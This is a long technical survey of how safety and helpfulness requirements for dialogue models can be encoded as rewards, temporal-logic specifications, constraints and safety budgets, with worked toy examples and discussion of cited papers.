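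For example, suppose the model that gives doses in milligrams or millilitres may now switch between them, but must eventually settle on one. The reward must make both "always milligrams" and "always millilitres" optimal. A policy that picks a unit at random each turn is a mixture of the two, so it must be optimal too, but it never settles. Adding a third automaton state that the model enters at each switch solves this, because the requirement is then that the model eventually stops entering that state. Hahn and colleagues list working translations for automata of that kind.

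The assumption about mixtures holds for discounted rewards. Hahn and colleagues also apply it to long-run averages, which seems too strong. If each switch of units earns a reward of −1, both consistent policies average 0, while the coin-tossing policy averages −0.5.

### Why a finite amount of training data gives no guarantee

Even with a perfect translation, the model still has to learn, and the usual standard for learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). An algorithm meets it if, after a number of samples fixed in advance, its policy is very likely to be close to optimal in any environment of a given size. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula's truth can always be determined within some fixed number of turns. Of the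 four requirements in the first table above, only the one about the opening question meets that condition.

An endless conversation can magnify a difference too small to detect. Suppose a model can encourage a reluctant user to see a doctor in two ways. On each turn, with a small probability p, the good way persuades the user to go and the bad way makes them refuse permanently. Otherwise, neither has any effect. However small p is, a model that always uses the good way will eventually succeed, and one that always uses the bad way will eventually fail. But the developer can't tell from the data which way is which until the data include at least one user's decision.

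To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, an algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number fixed in advance is always enough. With a limit of 50 turns, the problem disappears. If p is one in a million, even the good way succeeds in only about 0.005% of conversations, so choosing the wrong one costs almost nothing.

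Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms in simple environments. In one of them, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that "always" requirements have no PAC algorithm, and they linked this to a lack of robustness. In their example, the best policy is certain to meet a safety requirement, but after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities, the best policy is one that would be certain to fail in the original environment. Moving from simulated to real users could have the same effect. Discounted returns are robust to such small changes, which makes them easier to learn but prevents them from matching the requirement exactly.

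These theorems rule out a guarantee for every environment, but training may still succeed in a particular one, and Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms often work well in practice. Even in short chats, a PAC guarantee would also be of little use for a language model that reads whole transcripts. Its bound on the number of samples may grow with the number of states, and each possible transcript is a separate state, so there are far too many.

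### Ways around the limits

The simplest remedy is to choose a horizon, such as the next 10,000 turns. For language models, a horizon also makes it possible to rank models by their probability of avoiding violations. A model that samples its replies usually has some small chance of a violation at every turn. If that chance stays at one in a million, about 1% of 10,000-turn conversations contain a violation, compared with nearly all of them if it stays at one in a thousand. Over an endless conversation, both models are certain to commit a violation eventually, so both have zero probability of avoiding one.

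Another option is to weaken the logic, as Geometric LTL does by giving each temporal operator a random deadline. If the deadline for "eventually honoured" has a 1% chance of arriving at each turn, a cancellation after N turns is in time with probability 0.99ᴺ. This equals the careful policy's discounted return, so the designer again prefers the hasty policy once N reaches eleven. But the time pressure is now written into the requirement, where a reviewer can question it.

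Developers who know the environment can choose a discount factor close enough to 1 to rank the two policies correctly. If the careful policy never needs more than 100 turns, any γ above about 0.99895 works. Alur and colleagues describe earlier results showing that a high enough value exists for every LTL requirement and every finite environment, if the reward can use the state of a suitable automaton. But that value depends on the transition probabilities, which developers rarely know for real users.

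Without that knowledge, an algorithm can keep raising the discount factor. Le and colleagues use γ = 1 − 1/k in round k, while demanding more accurate solutions. They prove that from some round onwards every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. However, there is no general way to tell when it has reached that round.

#### Combining an objective with a constraint

Combining usefulness and safety into a single probability can also hide a trade-off between them. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, maximise the probability of meeting one omega-regular requirement while keeping the probability of meeting another above a threshold. In their example, action *a* is always safe and reaches a target half the time. Action *b* is more likely to both reach the target and stay safe, but it leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time.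 An agent that maximises the combined probability always chooses *b*. If the agent instead maximises the probability of reaching the target while staying safe at least 90% of the time, it chooses *b* only a quarter of the time, and the overall probability of reaching an unsafe state is 10%.

An optimal policy for such a problem may have to choose at random between two ways of behaving at the start and then keep to that choice forever. For an assistant with a long memory, this could mean that a random quarter of users face all of the risk. Everyone has the same odds beforehand, so the policy formally treats like users alike, but a designer may still find it unacceptable. If the constraint has to hold with certainty, an optimal policy without this initial random choice always exists.

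Wagner and colleagues also show that translating the objective and the constraint into rewards separately can fail. The translation by Le and colleagues sometimes gives no reward to a sequence that meets its requirement, and the constraint may force the agent to produce such sequences. Wagner and colleagues' 2025 translation therefore uses two machines with a shared state and makes the agent declare which loop it will stay in. Their learning algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and solves for the best policy under those estimates. The policy's shortfall on the objective and its violation of the constraint both shrink to zero as training continues indefinitely, but the algorithm guarantees nothing about either after a finite amount of training.

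## What stays inexpressible when the state is the whole transcript?

A reward that can use the whole transcript can reproduce any score for a complete conversation. Let u be the score, let h be the transcript so far, and let h·t be the same transcript with one more turn. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for the new turn as the change in the score:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These are called telescoping rewards because, in their sum, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The return is therefore the score of the complete transcript minus the score of the empty one. The empty transcript has the same score in every conversation, so returns rank transcripts exactly as u does, and average returns rank policies by their average score.

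In the following example, a judge scores a conversation out of 10 after each turn:

| Turn | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1: The user wants to stop taking sleeping tablets, and the model asks about the dose | 2 | +2 |
| 2: The user gives the dose, and the model explains how to discuss a gradual reduction with a doctor | 6 | +4 |
| 3: The user asks for a pasta recipe and gets one | 6 | 0 |
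| 4: The user asks whether wine would go with it tonight, and the model says yes | 1 | −5 |
| 5: The model remembers the tablets and corrects itself | 4 | +3 |

The rewards add up to the final score of 4. The judge can penalise the answer about wine only because it has read the first two turns. A developer could give all 4 points at the end and every return would be the same, but the model would get no indication of which reply lost five points. Errors in the intermediate scores also cancel. If the judge had given 8 instead of 6 after the third turn, the third reward would be +2 and the fourth −7, but the total would be the same.

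Discounting breaks the cancellation, but a developer can restore it by dividing the reward at turn n by γⁿ⁻¹, since the transcript shows which turn it is. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the reward at turn 51 by about 194, so it is simpler not to discount.

The telescoping reward does not have the limits of current-turn rewards. It can penalise supplying B only when A was supplied earlier, and it can enforce the ban on contradictions, for which no finite reward machine is large enough. A designer's preferences need to satisfy only the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, without the fifth condition that prevented an earlier turn from reversing a later choice.

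Subramani and colleagues consider complete and transitive rankings of probability distributions over transcripts, in environments with finitely many possible transcripts. If no transcript score can produce such a ranking, the ranking must violate at least one of the other two conditions, continuity and independence.

### The price of reading everything

A judge that scores a fifty-turn conversation after every turn must read 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns, unless it can reuse its work on earlier turns. If the reward depended only on the current turn, the judge would read 50. Bowling and colleagues warn that an observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the telescoping reward. Limited memory is a minor problem for a single chat, which a computer can easily store, but a serious one for an assistant whose record of a user covers several years.

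No state ever recurs, so an algorithm that learns a separate value for each state would learn almost nothing from one conversation that it could use in the next. The four-state machine for the two-part requirement avoids this problem because thousands of different conversations pass through its "A out" state.

Someone also has to supply the score. Developers often learn it from annotators who compare pairs of responses, and those comparisons may not fit any score. Suppose three annotators each rank three ways of handling a conversation with a distressed user:

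| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Give a hotline number | Keep listening | Ask about plans for self-harm |
| Second | Keep listening | Ask about plans for self-harm | Give a hotline number |
| Third | Ask about plans for self-harm | Give a hotline number | Keep listening |

Two of the three annotators prefer the hotline to listening, two prefer listening to asking, and two prefer asking to the hotline. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores for the three options can match all of them.

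*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how such cycles affect reward models. In the usual method, the difference between two rewards should equal the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Here the odds are 2 to 1 for each step of the cycle, so the three differences should add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to 0.

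A reward model's error then has two parts. One comes from failing to distinguish responses that annotators do distinguish, and the other from disagreements that no single number can fit. Representing responses in more detail reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles in the preferences. In experiments on three human preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

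If annotators compare whole conversations, the same trade-off should arise when a developer gives the reward model more of each conversation as input. This isn't a good reason to hide the earlier turns, because the cycles come from pooling the annotators' judgements, and hiding the turns only conceals their disagreement. A developer who writes down a single consistent ranking avoids the cycles.

### Preferring reliable models to erratic ones

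Skalse and Abate prove three limits on Markov rewards. When the state is the whole transcript, the one concerning risk no longer applies, but the other two still do.

Suppose one model answers 5 of a user's 11 questions well in every conversation. Another answers all 11 well in half of its conversations and none in the other half. With a reward of 1 for each good answer, the erratic model has the higher average return, 5.5 against 5. A designer who prefers the reliable model could score each conversation by the square root of the number of good answers. The reliable model then averages about 2.24 and the erratic one about 1.66.

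A result by Skalse and Abate restricts when a Markov reward can produce the new score. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and the returns of two Markov rewards put all sequences of states and replies in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A square root doesn't have this form, and neither do the standard risk-averse utility functions in economics.

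Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of states, including those that could never occur. When each state is a whole transcript, almost all such sequences are impossible, because a five-turn transcript can follow only its own first four turns. The states therefore form a tree, with the empty transcript at the root. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return.

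Under the telescoping reward, the first good answer earns √1 − √0 = 1, the second earns √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41, and the next three earn about 0.32, 0.27 and 0.24. The five rewards add up to about 2.24, as required.

The same method works for harms that grow faster than the information revealed. If each of four replies reveals a quarter of a person's profile, the information score of Mishra and colleagues gives them penalties of 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64, respectively.

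#### Does the reward need knowledge of the environment?

Skalse and Abate set aside the exception for trees because the designer would need a detailed understanding of the environment to construct the reward, and because the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

These objections don't apply to transcripts, though they would be good ones for a robot in a building that happened to be shaped like a tree. Transcripts form a tree because the program keeps a complete record. The designer can calculate √5 − √4 without knowing what users will type next, and the formula stays correct if the users change.

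The exception depends on keeping a good enough record. If a summary replaces the transcript and omits the number of good answers, a conversation with one good answer and a conversation with ten can lead to the same state. The next good answer must then earn the same reward in both. The designer doesn't need the whole transcript, though, since a running total would be enough. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on adding such a total, called a stock, to the state. With a stock in the state, rewards can express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

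### Limits on the failure rate

Suppose a developer wants no more than 1% of conversations to contain a dangerous reply. The developer ranks every model that meets this limit above every model that breaks it, and ranks the models that meet it by helpfulness.

| Model | Conversations that fail | Helpfulness | Required rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 0.60 | 2 |
| Balanced | 1% | 0.70 | 1 |
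| Risky | 2% | 0.80 | 3 |

The obvious reward adds up helpfulness and subtracts a penalty p for each failed conversation. The average returns are

- careful: 0.60
- balanced: 0.70 − 0.01p
- risky: 0.80 − 0.02p

The balanced model's return is always halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both. The risky model has the highest return when p is below 10, and the careful model does when p is above 10. All three tie at p = 10.

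A reward more complicated than a weighted sum wouldn't help. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks policies correctly by several average returns, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The theorem applies whatever the state is, so a longer memory makes no difference.

Imagine a fourth model that tosses a coin at the start of each conversation and then behaves like either the careful or the risky model until the end. It fails in 1% of conversations and has a helpfulness of 0.70, so the requirement ranks it level with the balanced model and above the two models it imitates. But its average return is the average of theirs, whatever the reward and however much of the transcript the reward uses. It therefore can't score higher than both. (A language model doesn't need a hidden coin to do this. By choosing suitable probabilities for each reply after each transcript,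 it can produce exactly the same mixture of conversations.)

The 1% limit violates independence. Since the careful model is better than the risky one, independence implies that replacing half of the careful model's conversations with the risky model's should give a worse result. Under the limit, the result is better because the mixture uses all of the permitted failures.

The same argument rules out ranking models by their worst result. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for helpfulness in English and 0.5 in Swahili, while another scores 0.5 in English and 0.9 in Swahili. If only the worse language counts, each model scores 0.5, but choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.7, the average in each language. Skalse and Abate also rule out ranking models by how many targets they reach, except in trivial cases, such as when every model reaches the same targets.

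#### How much does this matter in training?

A reward can still lead to the right model even if it doesn't rank every model correctly. If the balanced model's helpfulness were 0.71, it would have the highest return of the three for any penalty p between 9 and 11. But the developer would have to find that range, and it depends on the models training can produce. If failures are kept as a separate cost, the developer doesn't need to choose the penalty in advance.

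Whether the developer should want this ranking is also debatable. Subramani and colleagues ask whether going beyond scores for transcripts gains much if reasonable preferences satisfy continuity and independence. A failure doesn't suddenly become more harmful when the failure rate passes 1%. A developer who can say how many unanswered requests are as bad as one failure has a preference that a reward can express, and doesn't need the limit.

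People often agree on a limit without agreeing on that exchange rate, and a limit is easier for an outsider to check. This suggests using the limit to decide whether to release a model, not as a complete ranking of models during training. The developer can measure the failure rate with a reward, but must compare it with the limit afterwards, outside the reward. This is because any score for transcripts that rewards a model for reaching the limit also rewards it for doing better than the limit.

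### Safety before everything else

A stricter designer might refuse to give up any safety for more helpfulness. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this condition Safety First and defines it to mean that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. Under this condition, a model that completes a dangerous pair in one conversation in a billion, and is otherwise perfect, ranks below a model that refuses everything.

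This condition violates continuity, and no finite penalty can enforce it. Suppose the penalty for completing the pair is one million points, and one model scores 0.1 points higher on helpfulness than a second model that never completes the pair. The first model still has the higher return if it completes the pair in fewer than one in ten million conversations. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold but never reduces it to zero.

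If the designer's preferences satisfy the other three conditions, two numbers, one for safety and one for helpfulness, can replace the single reward. The comparison uses safety first and considers helpfulness only if the safety numbers are exactly equal. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent with four steps remaining gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From another starting point, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right. In a conversation, the telescoping formula works on each number separately, so each turn can receive a pair of rewards.

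Taken literally, this ranking would be a poor guide for training a language model. Two models will almost never have exactly the same chance of failure, so helpfulness would almost never affect the ranking. A model that refused nearly everything would rank above a useful one if it had just one fewer failure per trillion conversations. Most designers who say that safety comes first probably mean that the penalty for failure should be very large, which an ordinary reward can express.

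### Matching treatment in separate conversations

Suppose Anna and Ahmed ask the same question about a medicine, and there are two equally good answers, X and Y. Each user accounts for half of the conversations. The developer accepts either answer but wants the model to treat both users alike.

Let x₁ and y₁ be the returns from giving Anna answers X and Y, and let x₂ and y₂ be the corresponding returns for Ahmed. Each return may depend on everything in that user's transcript.

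| Anna gets | Ahmed gets | Average return | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | ½(x₁ + x₂) | Yes |
| Y | Y | ½(y₁ + y₂) | Yes |
| X | Y | ½(x₁ + y₂) | No |
| Y | X | ½(y₁ + x₂) | No |

The first two averages have the same sum as the last two, so the first two can't both be higher than each of the last two. The same identity rules out a current-turn reward for parts A and B, where one extra bit of memory solves the problem. Here, no amount of memory within a conversation helps, because Anna's answer never appears in Ahmed's transcript.

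The developer could reward X and penalise Y, as with milligrams and millilitres. This takes little work for one question with two good answers, but users ask a dialogue model an enormous number of questions, and someone would have to pick a standard answer to each.

#### Scoring conversations in groups

Alternatively, the reward could use more than one conversation. A training program could ask the same question once under each name and penalise the model if the answers differ. However, this also penalises harmless randomness. A model that gives both users X half the time treats them identically, but its answers differ in 50% of pairs. It would get a lower return than a model that treats them differently by giving X to Anna 90% of the time and to Ahmed 70% of the time, because that model's answers differ in only 34% of pairs.

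Running two independent conversations under each name fixes this. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if Anna gets X in her first and second conversations and 0 if she gets Y, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same for Ahmed. The program gives all four conversations a shared penalty of

(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

If Anna gets X with probability p and Ahmed gets it with probability q, the average penalty is (p − q)². This is 0 for the model that treats them identically and 0.04 for the one that doesn't. The penalty for a single group is sometimes negative, even though the average never is.

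This works because the state now covers four conversations. It measures only the difference between two kinds of answer, so a developer who also cared about tone or length would have to define and compare those too.

### What the user could still do

A transcript records only what happened, but the requirement that a user can always reach a human is about what could happen. Skalse and Abate call tasks with this kind of requirement modal, and represent them with a reward function that takes the environment's transition function as an input, along with the state and the reply.

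Suppose a customer-service model can end a chat either by sending the user to the company's app or by arranging a callback from a human the next day. At one company, the app has a button for reaching a human immediately, so the app is the better choice. At another, the app has no such button, so only the callback lets the user reach a human. If the transcripts at the two companies look the same, a reward computed only from the transcript must give each reply the same score at both, so it will rank the replies wrongly at at least one of them.

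A developer who knows which company the model works for can easily write the right reward. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that every modal task has an ordinary reward in each known environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. They argue that writing a separate reward for each environment isn't good enough, because the designer would have to list every state from which the goal is reachable, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments.

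In dialogue, developers can partly remedy this by describing the environment in the state, for example by listing support channels and their opening hours in the system's instructions. The same reward function can then penalise any reply that leaves the user with no open channel, at every company whose list is accurate. It would still miss obstacles that nobody wrote down, such as a telephone queue so long that callers give up.

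#### Possible in principle, or possible with this model?

Skalse and Abate count a human as reachable if some sequence of replies would lead to a transfer, even if the model would never give those replies. A model that could transfer the user at any time but always refuses would therefore meet the requirement that a human be reachable. Users care whether this particular model would transfer them if they asked.

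An ordinary reward can penalise a model for refusing to transfer users to a human if some users in training ask for a transfer. If none do, no reward can distinguish a model that would agree from one that wouldn't.

Linear temporal logic can't state the requirement either, because its formulas describe a single sequence of events. Computation tree logic also has operators for "on every possible continuation" and "on some possible continuation", so it can state the requirement as "at every point on every possible continuation, some possible continuation from that point reaches a human".

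Stating safety requirements in terms of what is possible also has a practical advantage, because simulated users may make a danger look rarer than it is. Suppose an assistant can delete a customer's account. If the reward penalises only wrongful deletions, and simulated users never confirm one by accident, the assistant learns nothing about the risk. A rule against ever reaching a point where one ambiguous "yes" would trigger deletion would still apply. Skalse and Abate make this argument for robots that move from a simulator to the real world.

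### Seventeen ways to rank policies

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 methods of ranking policies, including rewards, logics and separate objectives. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods. The table gives the results most relevant to dialogue.

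| Method | How it ranks policies | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | By the average discounted sum of rewards | Tasks that need memory outside the state |
| Reward machine | In the same way, but with a finite memory | Some requirements on endless conversations |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a formula is true | A strict ranking of three models that each always produce one fixed transcript |
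| Long-run average reward | By the average reward per turn | Differences that appear only in early turns |
| Score for transcripts | By the average score | Reaching a probability limit without a reward for exceeding it |
| Function of several average returns | By one number calculated from all the averages | Strict priority of one objective over another |
| Any ranking of several average returns | By comparing the lists of averages directly | Preferences between models that differ only in situations that never arise |
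| Direct ranking of policies | By listing which policy is better | Nothing |

A reward machine can express everything that a Markov reward can, and a score for transcripts can express everything that the first four methods can. But neither reward machines nor linear temporal logic is more expressive than the other. A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false, so it can sort fixed transcripts into at most two levels of quality. A reward machine can give three transcripts three different returns.

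In an endless conversation, a model with even a tiny constant chance per turn of violating "never supply both parts" has zero probability of obeying the rule, but reducing that chance to zero raises the probability to 1. With discounting, a reward machine's return can't jump like this, because a tiny change in the policy changes the return only slightly.

This advantage of temporal logic disappears if conversations have a maximum length, because a large enough reward machine can then assign any score to each transcript.

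The comparison covers only stationary policies. If the state is the whole transcript, this restriction excludes nothing, because any rule that chooses replies based on the conversation so far depends only on the current state.

#### Why not use the most expressive method?

A direct ranking of policies can express any requirement, but only because the designer has already compared every pair of policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods they compared is practical to optimise in general. They expect more expressive methods to be harder to use, although they didn't study this trade-off in detail.

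Scoring transcripts still allows dynamic programming, the main attraction of Markov rewards, but it makes every transcript a separate state. A limit on the failure rate rules out dynamic programming. Whether the balanced model can give one user a slightly risky answer then depends on how often it fails with all the others, so the answer has no fixed value.

Theoretical expressive power can also depend on unrealistic precision. Subramani and colleagues show that a Markov reward becomes as expressive as a score for transcripts if the designer may apply any function to the return of each conversation. This works by giving every transcript a different return. With nine possible turns, rewards of 1 to 9 and γ = 0.1, the turns 3, 1 and 4 have a return of 3.14, so the function can recover the whole conversation from the return. A fifty-turn conversation would need fifty digits, while computers normally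 store about sixteen. Similarly, a function of several average returns needs a separate reward function for every possible transition to reach its full power, which means 48 reward functions for just four states and three replies.

Some of these objectives may still be trainable. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the objective is a smooth function of the average returns, an algorithm could calculate how a small change to the policy would affect the result and adjust the policy accordingly. A strict 1% limit isn't smooth, because a small change in the failure rate usually doesn't change whether the model meets it. A developer using this approach would have to replace the limit with a penalty that rises steeply as the rate approaches 1%.

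## What do separate cost signals and safety budgets add?

Some requirements set a limit, such as "at most 1% of conversations may fail". A theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that no single reward ranks every model correctly under such a limit, however the state is defined. A developer can instead measure harm with a second number per turn, the cost signal, and train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost within the limit.

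The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It has all the components of an ordinary decision process, plus a cost function c(s, a), which gives a cost of zero or more to reply a in state s, and a limit d. If J_R(π) is the average return of policy π and J_C(π) is its average total cost per conversation, the problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The cost can have its own discount factor. Suppose c is 1 for the turn that completes a dangerous pair and 0 for every other turn. Without discounting, J_C is the share of conversations that fail, and setting d = 0.01 gives the 1% limit.

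A cost signal adds no memory, so the state still has to contain a note of which parts are out.

Someone also has to write the cost function. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. The state in their method includes the dialogue history, and each constraint, such as a ban on toxic replies, has its own cost and limit. But their main experiment uses a text-based navigation game, so it is unclear how well the method would work for conversations.

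### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to combine the two numbers with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. The developer first improves the model with the ordinary reward r − λc, and then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the update. With η at 100 and a limit of 1%, λ rises by 2 if the model fails in 3% of conversations. If the failure rate is below 1%, λ falls. The developer chooses the limit, and training adjusts the penalty to enforce it.

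Gao and colleagues adjust the penalty for compensation in their food-delivery model this way. The limit is a voucher rate of 30%, averaged over conversations of up to 15 rounds. The cost is a business expense, but a limit on harmful replies would have the same form.

Simple updates can make λ overshoot and swing back, so Gao and colleagues update it with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool. Its correction is a weighted sum of the current excess over the limit, the total excess so far, and the latest change in the excess. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed with different penalties.

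| Penalty for compensation | Voucher rate | User satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted by the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

With a simpler update rule, the voucher rate was 34.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty is too inflexible, but they report results for only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have produced a rate closer to 30%. The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret as a trade-off. A model with no penalty can behave exactly like the penalised one, so its lower score must come from differences in training or from noise.

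The limit held only approximately. The figures above are for the harder of two groups of simulated users, and with the easier group the same model's voucher rate was 34.6%. A 14-billion-parameter version stayed below 30% with both groups, at 27.5% and 28.7%. GPT-4.1, which had no training on this task, had a voucher rate of about 70%.

### When is a fixed penalty enough?

The right value of λ depends on the users and on what the model can do, so the developer cannot simply start with the value that training would eventually settle on. Suppose the model can behave only like the careful model or the risky model from the earlier example, which tie at a penalty of 10. If users start asking for dangerous combinations twice as often, the risky behaviour fails 4% of the time instead of 2%, and the tie moves to a penalty of 5.

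With the original users and a limit of 1%, the best policy is an equal mixture of the two behaviours, but no value of λ makes that mixture the only optimum. During training, λ would hover around 10 while the model switched between the two behaviours, and the developer would end up with whichever one the model had when training stopped.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy, so even a method that adjusts the weights during training can fail to find it. They instead include λ in the state and keep updating it while the trained policy runs. In the example above, λ would rise after a period of risky behaviour until the model became careful, then fall until the model became risky again. They prove that this procedure chooses actions as the optimal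 policy would. In a dialogue service, however, a user's risk would depend on when they logged in.

Language-model training often includes a term that removes this difficulty. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's replies have moved from those of the original model. The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × exp((r − λc)/β)

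The failure rate changes smoothly with λ. In the example, if the original model uses both behaviours equally often and β = 0.1, the failure rate is 1.1% at λ = 9, 1.0% at λ = 10 and 0.9% at λ = 11. A fixed penalty can now produce the right policy if the developer finds the right λ.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this fact to make replies safer without retraining the model. Their method, LARA, has four steps:

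1. Sample 20 replies from the model for each of 2,000 prompts.
2. Score every reply with one model for helpfulness (r) and another for harm (c).
3. Find λ by binary search, which works because raising λ never raises the average cost under the formula above.
4. When a user sends a prompt, sample several replies and send the one with the highest r − λc.

The limit applies to the cost of a complete reply, averaged over prompts and replies. The method doesn't track the remaining budget from one turn to the next.

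The table shows how λ depends on the limit for Llama-3.2-3B when it picks the best of 20 replies. Harmless replies can have negative costs on this scale, so lower limits are stricter.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | |

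Tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.25 roughly triples λ, and tightening it by another 0.25 multiplies λ by ten. A developer who guessed the penalty λ would have little idea which limit it enforced. The calibrated λ also depends on the prompts used for calibration, and different users may need a different λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest estimating λ on many resampled versions of the calibration set and using one of the higher estimates, but they don't analyse how well this works.

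When separate models scored the results on 1,024 test prompts, choosing among complete replies with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of limit, did better still. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge merging the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Their explanation is plausible, but the measured benefit then depends heavily on the judge.

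### Three promises about the same limit

All the limits so far apply to averages, which can hide a few very harmful conversations. Suppose the limit on a conversation's total cost is 1.0, and a developer tests three models on 1,000 conversations each.

| Model | Costs | Average | Share above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 900 conversations cost 0.2 and 100 cost 7 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Mostly steady | 995 cost 0.9 and 5 cost 7 | 0.93 | 0.5% |
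| Steady | All cost 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |

All three models keep the average cost within the limit. Only the last two keep the cost within the limit in at least 99% of conversations, and only the steady model does so in every conversation. The steady model also has the highest average cost, so a developer comparing only averages would consider it the least safe.

A safety requirement for almost every conversation can limit either how many conversations exceed the budget or the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst conversations, such as the worst 1%. The mostly steady model meets the first limit but not the second, because its ten worst conversations have an average cost of 3.95.

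*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows how to enforce either form by tracking the accumulated cost in the state and penalising conversations that exceed the limit. A fixed penalty reflects how many conversations exceed the limit, while one that grows with the excess also reflects how far they exceed it. The same approach works with several limits, such as one for privacy and another for medical risk, if the state contains a running total for each.

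The strictest guarantee is that the running total stays within the limit at every turn of every conversation. If costs are never negative, this is equivalent to keeping every final total within the limit, because the total can't decrease. If costs can be negative, a later good reply can cancel an earlier harm, which safety requirements are rarely meant to allow. For example, with a limit of 1, a conversation with costs of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 reaches 1.3 at the second turn but ends within the limit at 0.9.

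This guarantee differs from a cap on each turn, because a model that never exceeds a cost of 0.4 in a single reply can still do a lot of harm over twenty replies.

Papers often call the strictest guarantee "almost surely" safe, which in probability theory means safe with probability 1, not safe in almost every conversation. A language model with standard sampling gives nearly every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet this guarantee unless something blocks harmful replies.

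### A safety budget that runs down

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce the strictest promise with a safety budget, which is the total cost that a conversation may still incur. The budget is part of the state, so both the reward and the policy can use it. In terms of rewards, the method works as follows:

1. At the start of the conversation, set the balance z to the limit d.
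2. After each reply, update the balance, where γ_c is the discount factor for costs:

   z_next = (z − cost)/γ_c

3. Give the ordinary reward for helpfulness while z is zero or more, and a large penalty −n whenever it is negative.

Dividing by γ_c lets the same rule work at every turn. When costs are discounted, later ones use up less of the original budget, and enlarging the remaining budget has the same effect as shrinking those costs. Without discounting, the rule just subtracts the cost.

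Suppose a user asks about a neighbour, and each reply has a cost for the private details it reveals. The budget is 1.0 and there is no discounting.

| Turn | What the reply reveals | Cost | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The street the neighbour lives on | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | The car they drive | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Their working hours | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | The gym they visit in the evening | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

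The conversation fails at turn four, although the reply there reveals no more than the first one and less than the third. A cap of 0.5 per turn would not have flagged any of the replies. If the state includes the budget balance, the reward function can treat mentioning the gym as acceptable at turn one and as a violation at turn four.

A budget can't replace a record of which parts the model has already supplied. If parts A and B each cost 0.6, a budget of 1.0 prevents the model from supplying both, but it also prevents the model from harmlessly repeating part A. To enforce "never both" exactly, the cost must depend on a finite-state memory that distinguishes the two parts.

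#### Details that matter for conversations

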